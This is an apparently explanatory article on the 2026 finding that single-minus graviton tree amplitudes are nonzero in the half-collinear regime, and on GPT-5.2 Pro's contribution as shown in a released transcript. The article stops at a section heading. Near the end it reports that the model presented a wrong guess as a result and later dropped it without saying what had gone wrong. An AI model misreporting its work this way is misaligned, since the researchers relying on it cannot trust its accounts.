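# GPT-5.2 Pro's role in discovering nonzero single-minus graviton amplitudes

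## Why physicists expected these graviton amplitudes to vanish

On 4 March 2026 OpenAI announced a result about gravitons, the hypothetical quantum particles of gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that a class of graviton scattering amplitudes that physicists often presumed to be zero is nonzero under special conditions. Its authors come from the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge, Harvard and OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 Pro solved the central problem and wrote a preliminary draft of the paper. OpenAI (2026) also released a 110-page transcript of the initial exchange with the model, so outsiders can compare the company's account of who did what with a record of the work.

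### Amplitudes and helicity

A scattering amplitude is a number, usually complex, that a theory assigns to a given set of incoming and outgoing particles. Its squared magnitude gives the probability of that process. Physicists usually calculate amplitudes by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which represents one way the particles can merge and split. The simplest approximation, tree level, includes only diagrams without closed loops. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that even at tree level, the number of diagrams for n particles grows faster than exponentially with n, yet their sum often simplifies to a very short expression. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro this February paper as a template. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force and obey Yang–Mills theory. Gravitons obey Einstein's theory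 of gravity, but the two theories share enough structure that methods for one often work for the other.

Gluons and gravitons are massless, and each has either plus or minus helicity, which is the sign of its spin along its direction of motion. By convention, physicists label every particle in an amplitude as if it were outgoing, so an incoming particle's label is the opposite of its actual helicity. In a single-minus amplitude, one particle is labeled minus and the rest are labeled plus. A four-particle example is a collision between a plus particle and a minus particle that produces two plus particles.

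### Momenta as pairs of spinors

The argument that these amplitudes vanish, and the gap in it, are both easiest to see in a notation built for massless particles. Witten (2003), in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space*, gives a compact account of it. Arrange the four components of a momentum p in a suitable 2×2 matrix, and the determinant of the matrix equals p², the energy squared minus the spatial momentum squared. For a massless particle p² is zero. A 2×2 matrix with zero determinant is always the product of a column and a row, so one can write

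p = λ λ̃,

where λ and λ̃ are objects with two components each, called spinors.

Two particles i and j then have two basic products. The angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ is, up to a conventional sign, the determinant of the 2×2 matrix whose rows are λ_i and λ_j. The square bracket [ij] is the same thing for λ̃_i and λ̃_j. Either bracket vanishes exactly when its two spinors are proportional, and together they give the ordinary invariant of the pair:

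(p_i + p_j)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij].

Since p does not change if λ grows by some factor and λ̃ shrinks by the same factor, one can use that freedom to tidy up. Guevara and colleagues choose λ = (1, z) and λ̃ = ω(1, z̃). In this frame

⟨ij⟩ = z_i − z_j and [ij] = ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j).

The number ω plays the part of an energy, and its sign tells incoming from outgoing particles. The numbers z and z̃ describe direction.

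In the spacetime we live in, with one time direction and three of space, z̃ cannot be chosen freely. For real momenta, λ̃ must be plus or minus the complex conjugate of λ, so when ⟨ij⟩ is zero, [ij] is also zero and the two particles travel in parallel. Klein space is a purely mathematical spacetime with two time directions and two space directions. There λ and λ̃ are real and independent, so one bracket can vanish while the other does not.

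### Amplitudes with two minus particles

The best-known use of the brackets is for amplitudes with two minus particles and any number of pluses. Physicists call them MHV amplitudes, for "maximally helicity violating", because textbooks treat them as the most lopsided helicity arrangement that still gives a nonzero answer at tree level. For n gluons in a fixed cyclic order, with r and s the minus ones, the amplitude is, apart from constants and the condition that momentum is conserved,

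⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨n1⟩).

Parke and Taylor guessed this formula from small cases, and Berends and Giele proved it. It reduces a sum of order n! terms to one fraction.

Gravity has no cyclic order, so its MHV amplitude is more complicated. It can be written as a sum over spanning trees, which are all the ways to link the n − 2 plus gravitons together without forming a loop. Each link between gravitons a and b contributes a factor [ab]/⟨ab⟩, together with some angle brackets that involve the two minus gravitons, and each tree contributes the product of its factors. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) credits Bern, Dixon, Perelstein and Rozowsky with earlier equivalent formulas, and Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen with independently discovering the tree sum.

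A set of m points has m^(m−2) such trees, so for ten gravitons, with eight plus points, there are 262,144. The matrix-tree theorem replaces the sum over trees with one determinant. For three points whose links have weights a, b and c, the three possible trees add up to ab + bc + ca, which equals the determinant of the matrix with rows (a + b, −a) and (−a, a + c). The same method works for any number of points, and applying it to the graviton trees gives the determinant formula that Andrew Hodges found for MHV gravity amplitudes. Spanning trees and determinants were therefore ordinary tools for graviton amplitudes well before 2026, although OpenAI describes the model's use of a directed version of the theorem as surprising.

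### The standard argument

With only one minus particle the usual answer is simpler still: zero, for four or more particles. The gluon case shows why. A gluon has a polarization vector as well as a momentum, and the spinor form of these vectors, for a minus gluon 1 and a plus gluon a, is

ε₁⁻ = √2 |r]⟨1| / [r1] and ε_a⁺ = √2 |r⟩[a| / ⟨ra⟩.

Here |1⟩ is another notation for λ₁, |a] for λ̃_a, and so on. The letter r marks reference spinors, which one may choose freely because the choice affects only the description, not the amplitude.

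Guevara and colleagues give this argument in the gluon paper. The product of any two plus polarizations contains ⟨rr⟩, which is zero. The product of the minus polarization with a plus one contains ⟨1r⟩, which is also zero if we choose |r⟩ = |1⟩. With that choice, every polarization vector is orthogonal to every other. Each term of the amplitude contains all n polarization vectors, and each of them must pair with some vector to give a number. Since they give zero with one another, a nonzero term would have to pair them all with momenta. But momenta appear in the numerator only through the vertices, the points where lines meet in a diagram, and a tree with n outer lines supplies at most n − 2 momenta. That is too few for n polarization vectors, so every term is zero.

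The same counting argument gives the same result for gravity, with the numbers doubled. A graviton's polarization is two copies of a gluon's, so there are 2n polarization vectors to pair. Each vertex contributes two powers of momentum, for a total of at most 2n − 4, which is too few to pair with all the vectors.

Physicists also had other reasons to expect the zeros. Chalmers and Siegel (1996), in *The self-dual sector of QCD amplitudes*, derive them from an identity of supersymmetry, a symmetry between particles of different spin. Its consequences hold for gluon trees even in theories that lack the symmetry. Miller reviews a third proof, perhaps the most instructive. It starts with the sum of all tree diagrams in which the plus particles are physical but the one minus particle is off shell, meaning that its p² need not be zero. This sum is a Berends–Giele current, which can be built recursively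 from smaller currents. LSZ reduction turns the current into an amplitude by multiplying it by the off-shell particle's p² and then letting p² go to zero. If the current stays finite, the amplitude is zero.

### The loophole

All three proofs hold for momenta in general position, but they break down when certain angle brackets vanish. If ⟨1a⟩ = 0 for some plus particle a, choosing |r⟩ = |1⟩ puts a zero in the denominator of ε_a⁺, and the polarization vector becomes infinite. Miller's version relies on the current being finite. For gravity, the current is again a sum over spanning trees with a factor [ij]/⟨ij⟩ on every link, so it blows up when the angle brackets vanish, and "p² times a finite number" becomes zero times infinity. The supersymmetric proof has the same limitation. *Twistors, strings and supersymmetric gauge theories* (2008) notes that it needs the λ_i to differ from one another.

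The argument fails for the amplitude with two plus gravitons and one minus. The current is proportional to [12]/⟨12⟩, and p² is ⟨12⟩[12], so ⟨12⟩ cancels in their product, leaving [12]² instead of zero. Physicists have long accepted this three-particle amplitude as an exception. When three massless momenta add up to zero, (p_i + p_j)² = 0 for every pair, so at least one of each pair's two brackets vanishes. For real momenta in our own spacetime, both brackets vanish and so does the amplitude, but it can be nonzero in Klein space or with complex momenta.

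What the two papers of 2026 add is that the exception does not stop at three. According to Guevara and colleagues, an induction on the number of gluons shows that a single-minus amplitude can be nonzero only where all the angle brackets vanish together. They call these momenta the half-collinear regime:

⟨ij⟩ = 0 for all i and j, with the [ij] left free.

In the frame above, all the z_i are equal, while the ω_i and z̃_i can differ. Real momenta in Klein space can satisfy these conditions.

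A failed proof that something is zero does not make it nonzero, of course, and the papers have to calculate. The calculation turns on how one treats a denominator at the point where it vanishes. Feynman's prescription adds an infinitesimal imaginary term iε to p². That looks harmless, but consider

1/(x + iε) − 1/(x − iε).

As ε shrinks, this difference goes to zero for every x other than x = 0, but its integral over x stays at −2πi. The limit is a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike with a finite area. The single-minus amplitudes are spikes of this sort, so evaluating the formula at generic momenta correctly gives zero.

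An ordinary n-particle amplitude contains four delta functions, one for each component of momentum that has to balance. The single-minus amplitude contains n − 1 that line up the z_i and two that enforce the rest of momentum conservation, for a total of n + 1. For n = 3 that is the usual four, which is why the three-particle case never looked like a special locus. For n = 4 it is five, and each extra particle further restricts the region where the amplitude is nonzero.

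For example, four gravitons can have equal z, with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2). Momentum is conserved because the ω_i sum to zero, as do the products ω_i z̃_i. All the angle brackets are zero, but [12] = −1, [13] = −5 and [23] = −4. For these values, the four-graviton formula of Guevara and colleagues gives 24 for the stripped amplitude, which is the amplitude without its delta functions and a universal prefactor.

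These amplitudes don't predict anything a detector could measure. Klein space is not the spacetime we live in, and real gravitons with vanishing angle brackets would be moving in parallel. Physicists work in Klein space because it is convenient, and they can normally justify doing so. Witten remarks that the choice of signature (the number of time and space directions) hardly matters, since the amplitudes are analytic functions of the spinors, and *A Googly Amplitude from the B-model in Twistor Space* (2004) relies on the same easy continuation back to ordinary spacetime. It is less clear that this justification covers the new amplitudes, because they contain delta functions, which are not analytic and can't simply be continued from one signature to another. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues say they believe single-minus amplitudes also exist for complex momenta, but they leave the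 continuation as an open question.

### Earlier sightings of the exception

Physicists commonly stated the old belief without qualification. *A cubic action for self-dual Yang-Mills* (1992) describes it as a striking property of the theory that the tree diagrams for four or more physical particles sum to zero. Its author checked this for up to six particles and expected it to hold for more. Krasnov's *Self-Dual Gravity* (2016) makes the same statement about gluon trees with more than three legs. Neither passage explicitly makes an exception for special momenta.

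Witten's paper is the most interesting case, because he found the right place and then concluded that nothing was there. His subject was what happens to gluon amplitudes after a Fourier transform to twistor space, a space introduced by Roger Penrose in which every particle corresponds to a point. Witten conjectured that an amplitude is nonzero there only if all the points lie on a curve of degree

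d = q − 1 + l,

where q is the number of minus gluons and l the number of loops. Two minuses at tree level give d = 1, a straight line, and he could verify this from the Parke–Taylor formula. One minus gives d = 0, and a curve of degree zero is a single point. So all the gluons of a single-minus amplitude must sit at the same point of twistor space. That makes all their λ_i proportional, which is the half-collinear regime under another name.

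From there he reasoned that every product p_i · p_j would be zero and that, because a proper scattering amplitude for four or more particles has to depend on such products, the amplitude must vanish. But the square brackets can still vary when every p_i · p_j is zero, and an amplitude can depend on them. Guevara and colleagues cite Witten's observation of this in a footnote to the gluon paper.

Berkovits (2004), in *Self-Dual Super-Yang-Mills as a String Theory in $(x,\theta)$ Space*, came closer. He built a string theory for a supersymmetric relative of self-dual Yang–Mills theory and showed that its tree amplitudes vanish unless all the momenta lie in one "self-dual plane", where every angle bracket is zero. This makes the exception explicit for any number of particles, but Berkovits uses it only to confirm that the string theory has the right properties and does not calculate the amplitudes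 inside the plane. The 2008 text on twistors and gauge theory states both parts of the point, the single location in twistor space and the gap in the supersymmetric proof, in consecutive sentences, but does not pursue it either.

OpenAI's summary, that physicists long assumed these interactions to vanish, fairly describes the usual statement but slightly overstates what anyone had proved. A few people had noticed the exceptional momenta, but these earlier papers do not give a value for the amplitude at those momenta with four or more particles, or a reason to think the value would be worth calculating.

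### The puzzle in self-dual gravity

Self-dual gravity is a simplified version of Einstein's theory in which the curvature of spacetime equals its own dual, a kind of mirror image formed by exchanging directions. Miller describes its solutions as spacetimes that contain gravitational waves of plus helicity and none of minus helicity. In ordinary spacetime, every solution except flat space must be complex-valued, but in Klein space solutions can be real, so Klein space is a fairly natural setting for this theory.

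Self-dual gravity has only one kind of vertex, where two plus lines and one minus line meet. A tree with V vertices therefore has V minus ends and 2V plus ends. Each of its V − 1 internal lines joins a minus end to a plus end, which leaves one minus end and V + 1 plus ends, so every tree diagram in the theory is single-minus. If these diagrams sum to zero for more than three particles, the theory has practically no scattering at tree level. Its only other amplitudes have all pluses and a single loop.

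Vanishing amplitudes are hard to reconcile with the classical theory. The sum of all tree diagrams should give the classical solution, and self-dual gravity has many classical solutions. Penrose showed how to construct them with twistor methods in 1976, and an infinite-dimensional symmetry, now called Lw(1+∞), generates them. Guevara and colleagues ask how such a rich set of solutions could correspond to tree amplitudes that are nearly all trivial. The same question comes up in the gluon paper for self-dual Yang–Mills theory.

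The puzzle may not have been very deep. The Berends–Giele currents, which have one off-shell leg, are nonzero for any number of plus gravitons, and physicists can assemble classical solutions from them. So the theory had a rich structure that its on-shell amplitudes lacked. There was also an accepted explanation for the zeros. *Celestial chiral algebras, colour-kinematics duality and integrability* (2022) interprets them as a sign that the classical theory is integrable, meaning that an infinite tower of symmetries makes it solvable. These symmetries impose so many conditions that no nonzero amplitude can satisfy them all.

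That explanation still holds for generic momenta, but the new result shows that nonzero amplitudes exist in the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues argue that, for a restricted range of momenta and with some assumptions about analyticity, Lw(1+∞) determines these amplitudes rather than forbidding them. It is not yet clear whether they fully account for Penrose's solutions. The gluon paper says only that single-minus amplitudes "potentially" resolve the tension in Yang–Mills theory, and the same caution seems right for gravity, since neither paper reconstructs a general classical solution from the tree amplitudes.

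## The gluon paper of February 2026 that the model was given

The researchers' first prompt to GPT-5.2 Pro about gravitons contained the full LaTeX source of *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, which the same five authors had posted on 12 February 2026. The paper gave the model a recursion, a proof to imitate and an identity for handling denominators that vanish together. Its main formula had come from GPT-5.2 Pro, and the proof from another OpenAI model.

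### A year without a simple formula

Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study suspected that single-minus gluon amplitudes need not vanish. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Guevara worked out a very complicated expression for them, which the three could not simplify. They tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, but "it just fumbled," Strominger said. They spent more than a year on the problem without real progress, according to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, a podcast page based on an interview with their co-author Alex Lupsasca.

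Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, had taken leave from Vanderbilt in October 2025 to join OpenAI's new science program. He invited Strominger to visit in January and bring a hard problem. Strominger chose this problem because it had resisted a sustained effort but was easy to state precisely. According to the Harvard Gazette, neither expected a breakthrough. Lupsasca thought the model would probably fail in some instructive way. He said on Latent Space that it had solved the problem before Strominger's plane landed. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president who leads the science program, became the fifth author, "on behalf of OpenAI".

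### The master identity

In a Feynman diagram, every internal line contributes a denominator p² + iε. In the half-collinear regime, where all the angle brackets vanish, many of these denominators go to zero at once. Guevara and colleagues handle this with what they call the master identity.

It starts from ordinary algebra. Suppose that a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ = 0 and that none of the b's is zero. Then

Σ_i a_i / ∏_{j≠i} b_j = 0,

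because putting the fractions over a common denominator makes the numerator Σ a_i b_i. The master identity also covers the point where all the b's vanish, which is where the iε matters:

δ(Σ a_k b_k) Σ_i a_i / ∏_{j≠i} (b_j + iε) = i^(1−n) [∏ Θ(a_i) − ∏ Θ(−a_i)] ∏ δ(b_i).

Here Θ(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x, and the delta functions have area 2π. The right-hand side is a spike at b = 0. Apart from the power of i, its coefficient is +1 if all the a's are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and 0 if their signs are mixed.

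Physicists already knew the case n = 2. The proof for the other cases uses a Fourier transform, treating the b's as energies and introducing a time t_i for each. Every 1/(b_j + iε) then becomes a step function, and the sum becomes the derivative of a product, ∏ Θ(γa_i − t_i), with respect to an auxiliary variable γ. Integrating over γ leaves the product's value at γ = +∞ minus its value at γ = −∞. The product is 1 at γ = +∞ only if every a is positive, and at γ = −∞ only if every a is negative.

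### The ordered recursion

Gluon amplitudes come with a fixed cyclic order, which makes them simpler than graviton amplitudes. The Berends–Giele current for an ordered list of plus gluons obeys

F_{1…m} = 1/(p² + iε) × Σ_j [λ̃_{1…j}, λ̃_{j+1…m}] F_{1…j} F_{j+1…m},

where p is the total momentum and λ̃_{1…j} is the sum of the first j λ̃'s. That is, one cuts the list in two at every possible place, multiplies the currents of the two halves and adds up the results. For generic momenta the solution is a product of 1/(z_k − z_{k+1}) over neighbors, which is the Parke–Taylor denominator with one link of the circle removed.

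When all the z's coincide, this product no longer solves the equation exactly. The master identity gives the error, which is a spike whose coefficient the authors call the vertex function V. Write sg_{ij} for the sign of [ij], and sg_{1,23} for the sign of the bracket between λ̃₁ and λ̃₂ + λ̃₃. Then

V_{1…n} = ∏_{k=1}^{n−1} sg_{k,k+1} Θ(−[λ̃_{1…k}, λ̃_{k+1…n}] / [k,k+1]).

V is nonzero only if, at every cut in the list, the bracket of the two halves and the bracket of the two gluons next to the cut have opposite signs. A companion function, V̄, has a plus sign inside Θ and is nonzero only if the two signs agree at every cut.

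To get the full current, one divides the list into consecutive blocks, each of which has collapsed to a single value of z. A block S contributes a number Ā_S, which is 1 for a single gluon and 0 for a pair. For longer blocks,

Ā_S = −Σ V_{S₁…S_A} Ā_{S₁} ⋯ Ā_{S_A},

where the sum runs over all ways to cut S into at least three smaller blocks. LSZ reduction, with a second use of the master identity, then gives the stripped amplitude:

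A_{1…n} = −Σ (V − V̄)_{S₁…S_A} Ā_{S₁} ⋯ Ā_{S_A},

summed over all ways to cut the list 2, …, n into blocks. This recursion holds throughout the half-collinear regime. Guevara and colleagues describe solving it as equivalent to summing the Feynman diagrams, but slightly simpler.

### From 32 terms to one product

The recursion gives sg₁₂ for three gluons and

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ (sg₁₂ sg₃₄ + sg₂₃ sg₄₁)

for four. Five gluons need eight terms. Six need 32, each a product of four signs. The authors print the six-gluon expression in full and add, "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

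They found one for part of the half-collinear regime. In the decay region, which they call R₁, there is some frame in which gluon 1 comes in and all the others go out, so that ω₁ is negative and every other ω is positive. (In Klein space the sign of a particle's energy can depend on the frame, so the definition asks only that one such frame exist.) In this region the low cases factorize:

A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

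A₁₂₃₄₅₆ = 1/16 (sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg_{1,23})(sg₄₅ + sg_{1,234})(sg₅₆ + sg₆₁).

The pattern suggests the general formula, the paper's equation 39:

A_{1…n} = 1/2^(n−2) × ∏_{m=2}^{n−1} (sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m}).

The stripped amplitude is a product of n − 2 factors. Each factor, with its share of the powers of two, is ½(±1 ± 1), which equals −1, 0 or +1, so the amplitude also equals −1, 0 or +1. As the momenta vary, it can change only where one of the brackets changes sign.

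Each factor depends on whether the average z̃ of outgoing gluons 2 to m, weighted by their energies ω, is above or below z̃₁, and on whether the next gluon's z̃ is higher or lower than gluon m's. If the average is above and the next z̃ is lower, the factor is +1. If the average is below and the next z̃ is higher, it is −1. In the other two cases it is 0, and the amplitude vanishes.

For example, let the incoming gluon have ω = −3 and z̃ = 2, and let three outgoing gluons have ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 5. These are the four-graviton momenta from the previous section, relabeled. The answer now depends on the order of the gluons:

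| z̃ of gluons 2, 3, 4 | Factor m = 2 | Factor m = 3 | Stripped amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 5, 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 5, 0, 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The three amplitudes add up to zero, as the U(1) decoupling identity requires. The identity holds because a gluon without color charge would not interact with the others. The Kleiss–Kuijf relations are a larger family of linear relations between different orderings.

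The formula must also satisfy Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how the amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy goes to zero. For gluon n, the amplitude must become ½(sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n1}) times the amplitude without that gluon. By momentum conservation, the last factor in the product equals this expression, so the formula passes immediately. The authors say checking the other outgoing gluons takes more work.

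Cyclicity is a weaker test than the paper's introduction suggests, because the formula singles out gluon 1 and Guevara and colleagues use cyclicity to extend it to the regions where another gluon is incoming. They also report verifying all these properties for the general recursion by explicit calculation, but leave the details to a later publication.

### The proof

The proof begins by showing that V vanishes for any consecutive group of two or more outgoing gluons. Cut such a group into a left part and a right part, with total energies Ω_L and Ω_R and average positions z̃_L and z̃_R. For V to be nonzero, z̃_R − z̃_L must have the opposite sign to the step z̃_{j+1} − z̃_j at every cut j. The authors rule this out with a "weighted-variance identity" that they do not write down. It can be written as

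Σ_i ω_i (z̃_i − z̄)² = Σ_j (Ω_L Ω_R / Ω)(z̃_R − z̃_L)(z̃_{j+1} − z̃_j),

where z̄ is the average over the whole group and Ω its total energy. The left-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. At that cut the two signs agree, and V is zero. The argument needs all the outgoing energies to be positive, which is why it works in the decay region and not everywhere.

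Without V, every block of two or more gluons has Ā = 0. The only term left in the recursion is the one that cuts the list 2, …, n into single gluons, so the amplitude is V̄_{2…n}.

The remaining step is to evaluate V̄. Momentum conservation turns the bracket between the two halves of the list into [λ̃₁, λ̃_{2…m}]. For any nonzero x and y, sg(x) Θ(y/x) = ½(sg x + sg y), and applying this to each factor of V̄ gives equation 39.

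The argument takes about a page once someone has the formula and the idea of testing V. OpenAI's post *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (13 February 2026) calls the argument a "formal proof". The published version is a sketch in ordinary mathematical language, and neither the paper nor the post mentions a proof checker.

### Who found what

According to the paper, GPT-5.2 Pro first conjectured equation 39, and "a new internal OpenAI model" then proved it. The authors checked the solution by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion and the identities above.

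According to OpenAI, the human authors worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then reduced these expressions to the short products, found the pattern and proposed the formula for all n. An "internal scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2" later spent roughly 12 hours on the problem, arrived at the same formula and proved it. "Scaffolded" usually means that extra software organizes a model's work, for instance by running many attempts. The Harvard Gazette also reports the 12 hours and says that the physicists spent another week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

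These accounts agree on the main points but leave unclear whether the prover was a new model, as the paper states, or GPT-5.2 with better scaffolding. It is also unclear how independently it rediscovered the formula. Latent Space reports that the team opened a fresh session with a prompt containing "the context of what they previously learned", and that the proof used a technique unknown to the authors. If the context included the conjecture, arriving at the same formula is weak confirmation, though the proof would be just as valid. The paper also doesn't state whether a person or a model came up with the master identity.

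The decay region matters more, because the short formula depends on it. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys credits GPT-5.2 Pro with helping to identify it. He wrote his doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind and drew on the paper and a Twitter thread by Lupsasca. Latent Space goes further, saying the model found the "half-collinear regime", but a footnote there describes one particle decaying into n − 1 others, which is the decay region. The half-collinear regime almost certainly came from the physicists, whose long expressions already assumed it. GPT-5.2 Pro most likely found the decay region or helped to find it. Krys points out that OpenAI did not release the gluon conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much prompting this took.

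### Was it known, and was it easy?

Parke and Taylor's 1986 formula is for amplitudes with two minus gluons, so it does not cover the gluon paper's result. Some readers mistakenly thought there was nothing new in the result. One commenter on Hacker News wrote that it "was all already figured out in 1986" and linked to Parke and Taylor's paper. Another replied that the gluon paper cites Parke and Taylor in its third paragraph.

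*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, argues that the key insight was knowing where to look. It traces that insight to Witten and to Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, and describes GPT-5.2's contribution as pattern recognition in structured symbolic expressions. This seems right about the half-collinear regime. But Witten only located the amplitudes and did not work out a formula for four or more gluons, so the physicists of 2026 had to add work of their own. "Pattern recognition" also describes the conjecture better than the proof, which the roundup mentions but omits from its summary of the model's contribution.

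Other skeptics compared the AI to a calculator that had simplified an expression. Krys calls this a strawman, because someone who uses computer algebra for such a task still has to know which manipulations to apply and in what order. The four-gluon case supports him. The general expression and the factorized one are equal only if

(sg₁₂ − sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ − sg₄₁) = 0,

which is true in the decay region and can fail outside it. No rearrangement of the signs alone will turn one into the other. One has to choose the region and then notice that some combinations of signs can't occur there. That is still a modest step at four gluons, and a good amplitudes researcher could find it. At six gluons, with 32 terms, it is harder to see.

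Krys was more impressed by the proof. He put his chance of producing it without strong assistance below 5%, and admitted that he did not fully follow the step in which V vanishes. He also ran a small test of whether a model could do the part that humans had done. With web search off, he asked Claude Opus 4.6, a strong public model in early 2026, about the standard vanishing argument. He used three increasingly explicit prompts and ran each three or four times. The model found the loophole only with the most explicit prompt, which stated that the argument fails in a specific kinematic regime and asked for the regime and the spacetime signature.

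Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study had encountered these degenerate scattering processes about fifteen years earlier. In a comment that OpenAI published with its post, he welcomed the simple formulas and said he had long felt that finding such formulas might be automatable. He thought this example "especially well-suited" to modern AI tools. This praise also suggests that the success may not carry over to problems where nobody knows what a good answer would look like. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the preprint "clearly journal-level research". OpenAI chose which comments to print, and Arkani-Hamed appears in the paper's acknowledgments for discussions, so neither endorsement is an independent review.

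Strominger was measured about how much work the AI had saved them. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he told the Harvard Gazette. "Maybe we'd have never gotten it." Lupsasca, by then an OpenAI employee, called the result the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. The physics blogger 4gravitons was more reserved. He wrote in *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (March 2026) that he could not find answers to most of his questions in the paper or the press release, and would have to interview people to get them.

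Specialists seem to have accepted the physics with little dispute. Miller's August 2026 review still lists single-minus tree amplitudes as zero except at three points, but a footnote corrects this, citing the recent work and describing the amplitudes as "not identically zero but … instead distributional". Miller works at the same institute as Guevara and was writing a paper with him, so he is well informed but not disinterested.

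### The step to gravitons

Guevara and colleagues wrote in the gluon paper that the construction "generalizes directly from gluon to graviton amplitudes", and said they would report the results elsewhere. The next day, 13 February, OpenAI announced that, with GPT-5.2's help, the amplitudes "have already been extended from gluons to gravitons". Krys dates the released graviton conversation to 17 February, four days later. Either the team had some graviton result before the recorded session began, or OpenAI described unfinished work as finished. If there was an earlier result, OpenAI has not said what it contained or whether it informed the later prompts.

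GPT-5.2 Pro therefore began the recorded session with a paper asserting that the generalization existed. The opening prompt in the transcript from OpenAI (2026) also included the sentence "The key manipulations occur in Appendices A and B". Appendix A contains the master identity, and Appendix B uses it to derive the gluon recursion.

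## From the gluon paper to a general graviton recursion

That opening prompt is on the first page of the transcript OpenAI released, a 110-page browser printout of a ChatGPT conversation. Over the first six prompts, GPT-5.2 Pro got from the gluon paper to a recursion that covers all half-collinear graviton momenta. On the way it presented a wrong guess as a result, and later dropped it without saying what had gone wrong.

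### The transcript

The page headers name the model as ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and give the time of printing as 2:01 a.m. on 28 February 2026, four days before the announcement. The LaTeX source of the gluon paper takes up most of the first 28 pages, followed by the calculations, and the model's LaTeX for the graviton paper takes up most of the last 24.

Twelve replies show a thinking time, ranging from about 17 to 37 minutes and totaling roughly five and a half hours. The printout contains only the finished replies, without the reasoning behind them or any code the model may have run, so readers can check the mathematics but not how the model arrived at it. The printout doesn't name the person typing, who evidently knew the subject well.

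On page 54, after the fourth reply, a marker reads "Branched from Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH". When a user copies a conversation up to some point and continues it in a new thread, ChatGPT leaves this kind of marker at the end of the copied part. So the first four exchanges come from an older thread, whose name suggests that it was itself a branch. The transcript is one path through at least two threads, although OpenAI calls it the "initial exchange". Nobody outside the team knows whether other branches went wrong or got further.

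The page footers contain thread identifiers, which in ChatGPT appear to begin with a creation time in hexadecimal. If these do, the released thread dates from early on 17 February (UTC), which agrees with Krys's date, and its parent thread is about five hours older. The project folder that holds them, "GR singmin", would date from 29 January, two weeks before the gluon paper appeared. Someone could have renamed the folder later, but an early start would fit OpenAI's statement of 13 February that the extension to gravitons already existed.

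The first six prompts account for almost three hours of the thinking time:

| Prompt | Request | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the gluon paper closely, especially the appendices | 30 min 32 s |
| 2 | Generalize it to gravity, using a given recursion and given conditions | 19 min 16 s |
| 3 | "go ahead", in reply to the model's offer to write out the details | 31 min 21 s |
| 4 | Treat momenta outside the decay region first | 34 min 34 s |
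| 5 | Verify one formula by an explicit LSZ calculation | 26 min 40 s |
| 6 | "yes please do that", in reply to an offer to work out four and five gravitons | 35 min 26 s |

### What the user supplied

The model's first reply is a summary of the two appendices, with no gravity in it. One line turned out to be useful later. The gluon paper lists the values to insert into its master identity, the rule for denominators that vanish together, but doesn't write out the relation that makes those values work. The model did:

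p²_{1…n} = Σ_r ⟨r, r+1⟩ [λ̃_{1…r}, λ̃_{r+1…n}].

The particles can be pictured as a chain 1–2–…–n. Cutting the chain at a link leaves two groups, and the link contributes its angle bracket times the square bracket of the two groups. The contributions from all the links add up to the square of the total momentum.

The second prompt set the task. The user wrote that "the manipulations are the same" as for gluons apart from two changes, and then spelled out both. The first was the recursion for the graviton current, the sum of diagrams with one off-shell leg:

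F_{i} = 1, F_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) × Σ [A,B]² F_A F_B.

Here S is a set of plus gravitons and P_S is their total momentum. The sum runs over all ways to divide S into two nonempty groups A and B, because gravitons have no order. [A,B] is the square bracket between the summed λ̃'s of the two groups.

The bracket [A,B] is squared because the self-dual graviton equation, in the form Miller uses, has a Poisson bracket in place of the gluon equation's commutator. That commutator is between two matrix-valued fields and accounts for color. The Poisson bracket is built from derivatives, so in terms of momenta it gives a second factor of [A,B].

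The other change concerned the conditions the answer had to satisfy. Full permutation symmetry replaced the color identities of the gluon paper, so the stripped amplitude M had to stay the same under any relabeling of the n gravitons. The user also gave a leading soft theorem, for graviton 1 with low energy:

M_{1…n} = Σ_{i=2}^{n} |[1i]| M_{2…n}.

The user allowed the model to leave aside the subleading soft theorem for the moment, and ended the prompt by wishing the model luck and calling it a brilliant theoretical physicist.

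The recursion was a lot of help because it is equivalent to the sum of all the relevant Feynman diagrams, so it already determines the amplitude. Solving it at the momenta where its denominators vanish was still hard, but the user had reduced the task to a well-posed mathematical problem with a close precedent. The pasted LaTeX contains a leftover comment, "{68.6}", that looks like an equation number from a longer set of notes. OpenAI's announcement mentions that the model received the gluon paper, but not that it received the gravity recursion.

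### From the recursion to spanning trees

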